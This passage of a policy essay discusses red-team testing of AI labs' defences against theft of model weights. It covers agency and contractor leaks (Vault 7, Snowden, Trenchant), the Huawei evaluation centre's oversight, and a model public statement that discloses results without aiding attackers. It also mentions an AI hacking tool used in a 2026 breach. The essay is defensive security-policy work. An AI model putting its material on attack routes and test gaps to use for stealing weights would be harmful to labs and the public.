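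The network had nevertheless passed its official certification and met all the CIA's requirements. The agency noticed the theft only when WikiLeaks announced it. The reviewers wrote that if the thief had secretly given the files to a foreign state, "we might still be unaware of the loss".

The most recent breach came to light on 24 November 2026. Hackers had got into a system that analyses public and commercial information for the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) and at least one other agency, according to The Straits Times' *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026). They had apparently used Artex, an AI hacking tool that a Chinese engineer released in July. Investigators took this as one sign that China might be responsible, but the evidence is weak because the tool was available to anyone. By early December, US officials suspected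 hackers tied to China of breaking into several agencies' systems, including "sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI", according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026).

"Sensitive" does not necessarily mean classified. *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI* (Starks, 2026) cites a source who said the November hack had not touched classified networks or information. It also mentions a recent intrusion at the NSA, but this may refer to trouble on the agency's classified internal network that month. Two people familiar with that problem did not believe it was a cyberattack, according to *NSA Net, agency’s classified internal network, faces unspecified disruptions* (Matishak, 2026).

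No outside hacker is known to have broken into a classified network in any of these five cases, though in 2008 a worm carried on a USB stick did spread through classified American military networks. Most of the agencies' known losses from classified systems were caused by people authorized to use them. A classified network would therefore probably protect a lab's test report quite well against hackers abroad, but much less well against a disloyal insider.

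Some of the findings would also have to leave the classified network, as repair instructions for engineers without clearances. A spy who read enough of these instructions could work out where the lab was weak. Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress told Starks that the November breach could similarly have shown the hackers what American analysts were searching for.

### Attacking, defending and keeping secrets

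People who cite these breaches against the agencies are raising three questions: whether an agency can attack well, whether it can defend well, and whether it can keep a lab's weaknesses secret.

The breaches are very weak evidence about how well the agencies can attack. If anything, the stolen tools show that the NSA was good at it, since other attackers used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry around the world. The CIA's reviewers found that its hackers had "prioritized building cyber weapons at the expense of securing their own systems". A unit like that could be an excellent red team even if it couldn't be trusted to store the results securely.

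A theft can still weaken an agency's ability to attack for a while, because targets learn to recognise the stolen tools. A Justice Department official said Pho's conduct had made some intelligence capabilities unusable, according to UPI (2018). In a letter to the court quoted by FindLaw, former NSA director Mike Rogers said the agency had to "abandon certain important initiatives". But the NSA has had years since then to build new tools.

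The breaches are better evidence about defence, especially where an agency was slow to fix a weakness it knew about. WGBH's *House Intel Panel Edward Snowden Was No Whistleblower* (2016) reports that three years after Snowden's leaks, the House committee was still concerned that the NSA had not done enough to prevent another mass disclosure. emptywheel's *Working Thread HPSCI's Full Unbelievably Shitty Snowden Report* (2016), a blogger's notes on the full report, lists complaints that the NSA had still not fixed its problem with removable drives and had taken over a year to make system administrators work in pairs. The blogger harshly criticises the committee's treatment of Snowden, and so had little reason to take its side. Despite the warning of the Snowden leaks, the CIA lost Vault 7 from a network without effective controls on drives. Senator Ron Wyden later argued that it had been a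 mistake to exempt intelligence agencies from the basic cybersecurity rules that other federal agencies must follow.

It is hard to say how bad this record is, because some of the world's best spies try to get into the NSA and the CIA all the time, and the public hears about the failures but not about the attempts the agencies stopped. Senator Warner's remark about Mythos and the NSA's classified systems concerned a test rather than a theft, but if it were literally true, it would also be relevant to the agency's defences.

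An agency that has failed to secure its own systems can still find weaknesses in a lab's. Its poor defences matter more if it also advises the lab on how to fix those weaknesses or vouches for the lab's security. For example, a lab that took the NSA's advice on stopping disloyal employees should ask whether the agency had followed that advice itself, and for how long.

The breaches are most relevant to whether an agency could keep a lab's weaknesses secret. A test report would be a few files among millions on networks like the ones Snowden and Schulte used. A thief could learn from it which attacks had worked, which had failed, and perhaps how long the lab's staff took to notice. An agency that tested five labs might also keep all the reports in one place, so one theft could expose all five labs.

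The risk depends heavily on how many people can read a report and for how long. Suppose each reader has a one-in-1,000 chance of leaking it each year (an invented figure). If 200 people can read it for ten years, the chance that at least one of them leaks it is about 86% (1 − 0.999^2,000). If ten people can read it for six months, the chance is about 0.5%. This calculation leaves out hackers, who could steal the file however few people were allowed to open it, though a shorter access period would give them less time to do so.

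### Private testers have lost secrets too

A lab that distrusted the agencies could hire a private firm, but private firms have been breached too. FireEye (2020) blamed a state-sponsored attacker for stealing its red-team tools, which it said contained no zero-days and relied on well-known methods. The theft led FireEye to discover the SolarWinds hack.

The attackers' main aim was more worrying for a lab. FireEye's chief executive said they had "primarily sought information related to certain government customers" (quoted by Cluley in *FireEye hacked. “State-sponsored attackers” blamed as Red Team tools stolen*). The company said at the time that it had seen no evidence that they took data from its main systems for storing client information. But a firm that tested AI labs would attract the same sort of attacker, looking for information about the labs.

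FireEye handled the theft much better than the CIA handled Vault 7. FireEye noticed the theft itself, and when it announced the breach, it published hundreds of countermeasures that let other organisations detect the stolen tools. The CIA had not prepared anything similar for its tools. FireEye's job was also easier, because it could publish ways of detecting well-known methods without revealing much.

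Trenchant's case is worse. Trenchant, part of the defence contractor L3Harris, sells zero-days and other hacking tools to the US government and its allies. Peter Williams, an executive who became its general manager, stole at least eight exploit components over three years and sold them to a Russian broker, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. He admitted that the thefts had cost the company $35 million and harmed American and Australian intelligence.

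Zetter Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* reports that Williams copied Trenchant's code to a portable hard drive because the company kept it on a network with no internet connection. When Trenchant learned in October 2024 that some of its tools had leaked, it had Williams oversee the investigation. The investigators concluded that nobody had compromised the secure network except a former employee, who had connected one of its devices to the internet. Trenchant later suspended and fired another employee, who told TechCrunch that the company had wrongly suspected him of stealing exploits. Williams signed one more contract with the Russian broker in June 2025, days before he met the FBI to discuss the theft.

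Williams had earlier worked for Australia's equivalent of the NSA, so experience in an intelligence agency is no guarantee of loyalty.

Stolen tools are also hard to contain. While still stealing tools, Williams noticed that a South Korean broker was using code he had written and sold to the Russians, and he kept selling. Two former employees told TechCrunch that Trenchant had built at least part of Coruna, an iPhone hacking kit, according to Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026). Criminals and other attackers have since used Coruna, but Help Net Security's *Coruna* (2026) reports that nobody knows how it reached so many of them. The suggestion that Williams sold it is speculation.

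There is no fair way to calculate whether agencies or firms are safer, because they hold different amounts of material and face different attackers, and many thefts from both presumably stay secret. A small firm has fewer people who could leak a report. But it may have nobody senior enough to investigate its own general manager, and it can't afford the NSA's guards and vetting.

### Keeping the findings safe

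Any tester might lose a report, so a lab should try to limit how much sensitive information the tester holds. The arrangements below would work for an agency or a private firm, but each makes it harder to check afterwards what the testers found and what the lab did about it.

The simplest safeguard is to leave the report at the lab. The testers would write it on a computer supplied by the lab and take away only a brief statement of the result. They would still remember a good deal, but a thief at the agency would find no report to copy. A paper copy in a safe would be better than a file on the lab's network, because a spy who could reach the model weights could probably reach the file too.

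The drawback is that the lab would then control the main evidence against itself. Before leaving, the testers could calculate the report's hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters a single word. The hash doesn't reveal the text, so the agency could keep it without much risk. If a regulator later asked the lab for the report, the regulator could recalculate the hash and compare it with the agency's copy to see whether anyone had edited the report. The lab could still claim to have lost the report, so the rules would have to penalise a lab that couldn't produce it.

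A second safeguard is to destroy the details once the lab has repaired the weaknesses. The repair makes the findings much less useful to a thief, but not useless, because a lab that once left passwords on a shared drive may do so again. Vault 7 supports deletion because CIA staff could still reach data they no longer needed. Deletion has to cover every copy, including backups, which people forget. CISA's red team found one of its first useful passwords in an old backup.

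Destroying the findings also destroys evidence someone might need later. If a spy stole the weights two years after a test, investigators could not tell whether the testers had warned the lab about that route, and an inspector general could not check whether the NSA had kept a flaw for its own use. The law also requires federal agencies to follow approved schedules when they delete official records. A reasonable compromise would be for a different team to confirm each repair before anyone deleted the details, and for the overseer to keep a short list of each weakness's severity, when the testers reported it and when the lab fixed it. The list would show, for example, that a lab took seven months to repair a critical weakness, but not how to exploit it.

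The testers could also divide the knowledge among themselves. After Vault 7, the CIA's reviewers recommended the "segmentation of knowledge, tools, and people" for its hacking tools. In a test of an AI lab, one team might know how to get into the network and another how to copy files from the servers that hold the weights. A disloyal member of either team could then sell only half of the method. Some evidence suggests that separation helps. The CIA kept the final versions of its tools in a better-protected folder on the same network, and the reviewers judged with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks had not obtained it. They cited both the folder's protection and its size, so the protection may not be the only reason it wasn't taken.

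But a state would combine the two halves, and teams that cannot talk to each other may miss an attack route that runs through both. Splitting the work also makes it harder to hold anyone responsible for a bad assessment, since each team can truthfully say it saw only its own part. Somebody has to read everything to judge the lab as a whole, and that person would be the most valuable one for a state to recruit. Williams held that kind of position at Trenchant. At least two people should therefore share the job, and neither should be able to copy the full report alone.

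A log of who opens the findings would make the testers more accountable and let them tell the lab exactly what a thief had seen, which the NSA could not do after Snowden or the CIA after Vault 7. The tester and the lab should agree in advance on what each will do if the findings leak, including how soon the tester must warn the lab. With a day's notice, a lab could change its passwords, block the attack routes it had not yet fixed and move its model weights.

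## How can a secret assessment give the public usable assurance?

Publishing a full account of a test would help the next attacker, but nobody outside can check a result that says only "passed". Both the lab and an agency that depends on its models may have reasons to want a pass published.

A partial solution is to publish facts about the test but keep the weaknesses it finds secret. Governments have tried this in other fields, with mixed results. The closest precedent is the British centre that examined Huawei's equipment.

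### Who ran the Huawei centre

In 2003 BT, which ran much of Britain's phone network, told officials that Huawei was interested in supplying part of a £10 billion upgrade. The Intelligence and Security Committee, a group of British parliamentarians who oversee the intelligence agencies, found in *Foreign involvement in the Critical National Infrastructure* (2013) that officials did not raise the security issues with ministers until 2006, a year after BT had signed the contract.

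Huawei's equipment was already going into the network, so the government looked for a way to manage the risk. In November 2010, under an agreement with the government, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire. Its staff searched Huawei's products for flaws that could endanger British networks. The UK Government's response (2013) reports that the committee thought the government had used Huawei's "reputational concerns" to get it to invest in the centre. AI labs that want governments and banks as customers have a similar incentive.

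Huawei owned the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), paid for all of it and employed its staff. But every employee needed Developed Vetting, the clearance Britain requires of its own intelligence officers, and GCHQ could use the vetting process to veto anyone. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *1st Annual Report* (2015) adds that the managing director had spent 40 years at GCHQ before joining Huawei.

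The parliamentary committee wrote that a "self-policing arrangement" was "highly unlikely either to provide, or to be seen to be providing" enough assurance, as quoted in Information Age's *MPs unconvinced by Huawei's cyber security unit*. It wanted GCHQ employees to staff the centre.

The government's National Security Adviser, Kim Darroch, disagreed in *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), arguing that outsiders would find it harder to see everything because Huawei had confidentiality agreements with hundreds of suppliers. An AI lab could make the same argument about its cloud and chip companies. Darroch recommended leaving the staff on Huawei's payroll, but letting GCHQ lead the choice of senior managers and creating a board to oversee the centre.

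The board first met in 2014. The head of GCHQ's cybersecurity work chaired it, a Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members included government officials, as well as executives from BT and Vodafone. They tried to reach a consensus, but GCHQ had the final say.

GCHQ, and later its NCSC, checked whether the centre's staff were competent. The accountancy firm Ernst & Young audited each year whether the centre could work independently of Huawei's headquarters. The government paid for this audit, and the auditors had the same clearance as the centre's staff. They examined budgets, hiring, purchasing, the choice of products to evaluate, help from headquarters and the writing of reports. A parent company could use any of these to weaken the centre without openly telling it to hide something.

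The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) says the audit for 2020 found mostly small problems. Huawei's letter giving the centre authority over its own money and hiring had lapsed just before Christmas, and headquarters had delivered six of nine hardware requests late. The board decided that neither had harmed the centre's work. It was more worried about a contractual matter that had in practice restricted the NCSC's choice of which products the centre examined.

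The auditors did not assess whether the whole arrangement was a good idea, how skilled the staff were, or who could get into the building or its computers. A clean audit was therefore good evidence that Huawei had followed the rules on independence, but no evidence that the centre had kept spies out.

### How the assurance became limited

In 2015 the board concluded that the risks from Huawei's equipment had been "sufficiently mitigated". It reached the same conclusion in its *2016 Annual Report* (2016). In its *Annual Report 2018* (2018), the board said it could provide "only limited assurance".

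One reason was that the centre's staff read source code, the text that programmers write, while phone networks run binaries, the programs that computers build from that text. Staff can learn little about a network from source code unless the binary running there was built from the same code. The board reported that Huawei's headquarters had sent the centre only a subset of its source code, and that its engineers could not reliably build the same binary twice. Huawei sent all the code again by December 2017, and every new package contained more code than the one it replaced.

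The earlier, more reassuring conclusions apparently came before anyone had shown that the centre was reading the right code. Someone who trusted them in 2016 would have been more confident than the evidence justified. A public statement about a lab should therefore include what the testers couldn't verify.

The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) was harsher. The centre had found several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues in 2018, and Huawei had made "no material progress" on the problems raised the year before. The board listed common types of flaw, such as default passwords and memory errors in publicly accessible software, but did not publish instructions for exploiting them. The phone companies received the detailed results directly, because they had to manage the risk.

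The board thought it had to publish some technical detail to "explain and substantiate" its lower level of assurance. It also reported that the NCSC did not believe Chinese state interference had caused the defects. Without that statement, many readers would probably have assumed the opposite.

All the board's members, including those from Huawei, agreed to the 2019 report. Huawei's agreement makes the report's criticisms more credible, since the company had good reason to dispute them. The board also said that the report contained its full analysis and had no confidential annex. A board overseeing tests of AI labs could rarely say that, but it could at least disclose that an annex existed.

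Later reports show how to describe progress without revealing much to attackers. In the *Annual Report 2020* (2020), the board repeated that its assurance was limited, but added that this did not mean British networks had become more vulnerable since the previous year. In 2021 it gave figures for circuit boards that used an outdated operating system. Huawei and the phone companies had updated or replaced 17% of them by the end of 2019 and dealt with another 35% in 2020. A further 23% had reached the end of their supported life, which left 25% to fix. An attacker would learn from these figures that the weakness still existed, but not where it was.

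An AI lab could copy much of this arrangement. The lab would pay for the work, the government would pay to check that the work was independent, and a board would publish its conclusions whether they improved or worsened. But the centre examined products and never attacked Huawei itself. Its clearance rules also kept it small. It had 39 staff at the end of 2020, and in earlier years it had turned away a significant number of candidates who were unlikely to get clearance. Four people it hired in 2017 and 2018 later failed vetting and had to leave.

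### Public versions of classified audits

American auditors have published findings about much more sensitive systems. In October 2018 GAO, which works for Congress, released a public report on cyberattack tests of weapons the Pentagon was developing. One two-person team took an hour to get into a weapon system and a day to gain full control of it. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. At one programme, the developers had fixed only one of the 20 vulnerabilities found in an earlier test.

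GAO did not name the weapons publicly, and it offered Congress a classified briefing on the details it left out. A foreign spy could learn that some American weapons had bad passwords, but not which ones. Readers also learned how little effort the attacks had taken, which is more informative than a list of technical faults. Withholding names protects dozens of weapons programmes better than it would protect five labs, because it is easier to guess which member of a small group a finding describes. Pooling results works better for banks for the same reason.

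The Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly sends Congress an unclassified annual report on its mock attacks on power plants. The report gives the number of exercises and how often the attackers could have destroyed a full set of vital equipment, while the details stay secret. Plant operators can't easily dismiss such a result as a technicality, because it describes what the attackers achieved. The equivalent result for an AI lab would be whether the testers could have stolen the model's weights.

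Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside American agencies, publish redacted or summarised versions of their secret audits. In 2018 the NSA's inspector general disclosed in an unclassified summary that the agency had not properly enforced its two-person rule at data centres and had not always scanned removable drives for viruses. These findings were embarrassing so soon after Snowden's leaks. If an inspector general can publish them about the NSA, a tester should be able to publish equally general findings about an AI lab.

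Neither GAO nor the inspectors general could simply take over testing labs. GAO audits the government, so it could check how well an agency tests labs, but it would need new powers to examine a lab directly. Inspectors general can lose their jobs if they displease a president. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the Pentagon's.

### Reviewers who can read the secrets

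The public can't check a summary against a secret assessment, so it has to trust whoever wrote the summary. One remedy is for an independent reviewer to read the secret assessment and say publicly whether the summary is fair.

In its 2013 report on Huawei, Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee drew on secret evidence from GCHQ and other agencies and put three asterisks wherever it had removed text. One numbered paragraph consists only of asterisks. This is frustrating to read, but the asterisks show readers roughly where text is missing. The committee still published a warning from senior intelligence officials that an attack through Huawei's equipment "would be very difficult to detect or prevent".

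A single reviewer can do this too. In 2016 David Anderson, a barrister who was then Britain's independent reviewer of terrorism laws, examined whether the intelligence agencies needed four powers to collect data or hack in bulk. He and a small security-cleared team read secret case studies and questioned the agencies. He reported publicly that the agencies had proved their case for three of the powers but not yet for the fourth, bulk hacking. His findings on the first three are more believable because he did not accept the agencies' whole case.

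The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is a similar body, whose cleared members can examine counterterrorism programmes and publish their conclusions. Its 2014 report on one NSA surveillance programme made many previously secret facts public. But Trump removed its three Democratic members in January 2025, which left it with one member and unable to do much of its work.

A reviewer of lab tests would need to read the full report, see the testers' logs and question the testers in private. The legislature should choose the reviewer for a fixed term, so that neither the lab nor the agency could threaten the reviewer's job. The agency could remove dangerous details from the reviewer's account, but it should have to mark each deletion and should not be able to change the conclusion. The reviewer would also need a few experienced hackers as advisers, since a judge or politician might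 not notice that the testers had avoided the hardest part of a network.

### The limits on CAISI's publications

CAISI used to publish some of its evaluations of AI models. In June 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed another outlet's report, based on several unnamed sources, that the administration had told CAISI to stop. *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings* (Miller, 2026) attributed the instruction to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and gave national security as the reason. But Miller was writing for an investment website and did not cite a source.

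There is better evidence that the publications did stop. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that in August Congress had started asking why. By then the government had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics worried that the White House might alter or soften the centre's findings to please the industry. Others thought the closer relationship might bring it more money than its $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

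Outsiders have also struggled to learn how the government's voluntary testing scheme works. The non-profit Protect Democracy sued federal agencies for the details, as Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The government soon released 132 pages, but these revealed the scheme only "very partly", according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The government later refused to hand over key documents despite reaching an agreement with the group in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

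All of this concerns tests of models, and the government would have stronger reasons to keep quiet about a test of a lab's defences. An agency's promise to publish later would therefore give the public little assurance. Congress could instead pass a law, before any test began, that specified what a short public statement must include, set a deadline and named the official responsible for publishing it. An administration might still break that law, but Congress and the courts would then have a specific requirement to enforce.

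### A sample public statement

Here is what such a statement might contain for an invented lab.

| Field | Sample entry | What a reader learns | What an attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker imitated | OC4 hacking and insider access; no attempt at OC5 | How strong an attack the result covers | That nobody has tested the lab against OC5 |
| Scope | Theft of model weights from the lab's own and rented servers | That the test did not cover stolen research or sabotage | Which targets the testers ignored |
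| Exclusions | No recruitment of staff or tampering with deliveries; one supplier refused permission | Which methods the result says nothing about | Where untested routes may exist |
| Duration | Nine months, 14 testers, starting with an ordinary employee's login | How much effort and help the testers had | Almost nothing |
| Date | Attack ended on 30 June 2027 | How old the result is | Almost nothing |
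| Tester | A named private firm that a regulator chose and paid; it found 12 of 20 hidden routes on an agency's practice network | How good the testers were and who could influence them | Whose computers or staff might give away the full report |
| Severity of findings | Testers copied a dummy file by two routes; nine lesser weaknesses | That the lab failed at first | That two routes existed in June |
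| Repairs confirmed | Both routes and seven lesser weaknesses, checked by a second team | How much the lab has fixed | That two lesser weaknesses remain |
| Expiry | 31 December 2027, or earlier if the weights move to another data centre | When to stop relying on the result | Roughly when to expect another test |

The fields about the attacker and the tester matter most when a lab has a clean result, and they give a spy very little. In the earlier example, 80% of labs have a route that a state could use. If a reader thinks a lab's tester was equally likely to be one who finds 30% of routes or one who finds 90%, a bare "passed" lowers the reader's estimate for that lab from 80% to about 62%. Learning which tester it was should raise the estimate to 74% if it was the weaker one, or lower it to 29% if it was the stronger one.

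Exclusions are harder to publish safely. The lab can safely admit that testers didn't blackmail anyone, because a spy already knows that lawful testers can't. A supplier's refusal to take part is more useful to an attacker, who might try that supplier first. The statement could give the number of refusals without naming the companies. It could also combine small exclusions into broad categories, as long as the cleared reviewer agreed that this hid nothing important.

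Naming the testing firm also creates a risk, because a foreign intelligence agency could try to recruit the firm's staff or break into its computers. But the agency might learn the name anyway from a job advertisement or an employee's online profile, and readers need the name to check whether the lab also pays the firm for other work. It is probably safer to publish the name only after the firm has handed over or destroyed its detailed findings.

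Some facts should stay secret even if customers would like to know them. A spy planning a theft could use the number of days the lab's staff took to notice the testers, so the statement could say only whether the staff noticed before the testers copied the file. Exact dates for individual repairs could also help an attacker who had kept old copies of the lab's software.

The fields need fixed definitions, or labs will argue about what they mean. A finding could count as "critical" if it let the testers copy the weights, or would have with one more step. The testers who found the weakness should grade it before the lab sees the grade. The lab can appeal the grade to the reviewer, and the statement should give both the original grade and the final one.

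Finally, the reviewer should sign the statement to confirm that the full report supports it and that nothing omitted would greatly change a reader's view. The statement should include the full report's hash.

### A lab that fails

Suppose the testers copy the dummy file and the lab can't close the route for two months. Publishing at once would tell criminal groups that the lab was open to attack. The regulator, the cloud provider and any other lab with the same weakness should hear immediately, as the British phone companies did, but the public could wait.

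The delay before publication has to be the same for every lab. If labs that passed published after a week and labs that failed published after four months, a week of silence would reveal the failure. A law could require every lab to publish its statement exactly 120 days after the attack ended, whatever the result. If a route was still open on that date, the lab would have to say so without describing it. That disclosure would be dangerous, but an unlimited extension would let a lab hide a serious weakness for years by never fixing it.

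Publishing a failure could also unfairly damage a lab's reputation. A lab that fails against OC4 testers may be much more secure than one that passes a cheap penetration test, but newspapers may report only that the first lab failed. Labs would then have a reason to ask for easier tests. The statement can reduce this problem by giving the grade of attacker and the result in the same sentence. Giving every large lab the same test would work better, because none could look good by choosing an easy one.

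### A lab that improves

A lab that repairs everything the testers found deserves credit, but the repairs don't justify announcing that it is now secure, because the testers may have missed other routes of attack. If testers find each route with probability *d* and have found *k* of them, a rough estimate of the number that existed before the repairs is *k*/*d*.

The testers in the sample statement found 12 of the 20 routes on the practice network, so *d* is 60%. They found two routes at the lab, which suggests that about 3.3 existed and that about one remains after the repairs. If they had found only 6 of the 20 practice routes, the same two findings would suggest about 6.7 routes at the lab, with nearly five still open. The estimate is crude because two findings are very few and the lab's routes may be harder to find than the practice ones. But readers need both the number of routes found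 and the testers' score to make even a crude estimate.

Huawei's experience supports this caution, because the company fixed individual faults faster than it changed the practices that produced them. In its 2021 report, the HCSEC Oversight Board said that Huawei had repaired all the vulnerabilities the centre had found and reported during 2020. But the board saw no overall improvement towards the quality that the NCSC expected, because the centre kept finding new issues.

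The statement should therefore keep the original result and add the retest result beside it. It should also disclose whether the second team checked only the two repaired routes or searched for new ones from the beginning. Finding no new routes in that broader search would give the lab much better evidence of progress.

### An agency that refuses to comment

The NSA might neither confirm nor deny that it had tested a lab. The public could infer something from that response only if the agency sometimes confirmed or denied testing other labs.

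In the earlier example, 80 of 100 labs have a route, and the tester finds 90% of routes. So 72 labs fail and 28 pass, including 8 whose routes the tester missed. If the agency never comments on any lab, a reader learns nothing from its silence and should still put each lab's chance of having a route at 80%. If the agency instead lets labs announce good results, and half of those that pass do so, the silent group contains the 72 that failed and 14 that passed. Of those 86 labs, 76 have a route, so a reader should put the chance for a silent lab at 88%.

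An agency therefore can't protect labs that failed by staying silent about them while labs that passed advertise their results. The agency would also mislead the public if it refused to disclose the result after a lab boasted that "the NSA tested us." The contract should forbid a lab from mentioning a secret test unless the lab publishes every field of the statement, and the reviewer should be free to correct a lab that breaks this rule.

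The agency may have a good reason to hide its part in a test, such as protecting an undercover employee. In that case the reviewer could publish the statement and describe the tester only as "a government team at OC4 or above". Readers would then have to rely on the reviewer to check for conflicts of interest. If even the reviewer can't comment, the public should treat the lab as untested.

### Governments that don't trust the tester

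The NSA reportedly targeted Angela Merkel's phone when she was chancellor, so a favorable NSA report might not reassure a German minister deciding whether hospitals should rely on an American lab's model. The sample statement would help by separating what the testers did from what they concluded. But a government that suspected the NSA of keeping flaws secret so it could exploit them would also suspect it of leaving them out of the statement.

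Under an international arrangement called the Common Criteria, about 30 countries accept security certificates that other members have issued for products such as firewalls. Since 2014 they have generally accepted only certificates for the lower levels of scrutiny, though some European countries accept higher levels from one another. So governments trust foreign testers more readily to check defences against weak attackers than against the strong ones an AI lab would need to be tested against.

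Allied agencies could test a lab together instead. A small precedent is the joint evaluation of a model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that CAISI's predecessor and Britain's AISI published in November 2024. A joint attack on a lab's network would be far more intrusive, but each agency could see how hard the other was trying, and both would have to sign the public statement.

The credibility of a joint test depends on which allies take part. The NSA and GCHQ work together so closely that a sceptical government might count them as one tester. Britain's rules for disclosing flaws also exempt some that a foreign partner has shared, so the two agencies could keep a useful flaw secret without either breaking its rules. Germany and France both have civilian cyber agencies that are separate from their foreign intelligence services. An observer from one of these, with access to the testers' logs,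 might reassure other Europeans more than a second intelligence agency would.

If more agencies took part, more people could leak the findings. At the leak rate assumed earlier, ten readers with access for six months create a leak risk of about 0.5%, and adding ten from another country raises it to about 1%. The increase seems acceptable unless the second country copies the report into a system that hundreds of people can search. To avoid that, its readers could view the report at the lab and take away only the public statement and the hash.

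American labs might refuse a joint test. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported in September that AISI would not get access to the two companies' new models, and that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra by the start of December, so OpenAI's refusal, if it ever took full effect, did not last. A lab that hesitates to share a model with an allied government will probably be much more reluctant to let that government attack its servers. European governments have some influence, because they could make a joint test a condition of buying the lab's products.

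A joint test could also make it harder for one government to suppress the result. If the White House told an American agency not to publish, the British or German partner might still publish. But intelligence partners normally need each other's consent before disclosing shared information, and a partner that published without it could lose access to much more intelligence than one test report. The governments would therefore have to agree before the attack began that each could publish all nine fields on the due date without asking the others.
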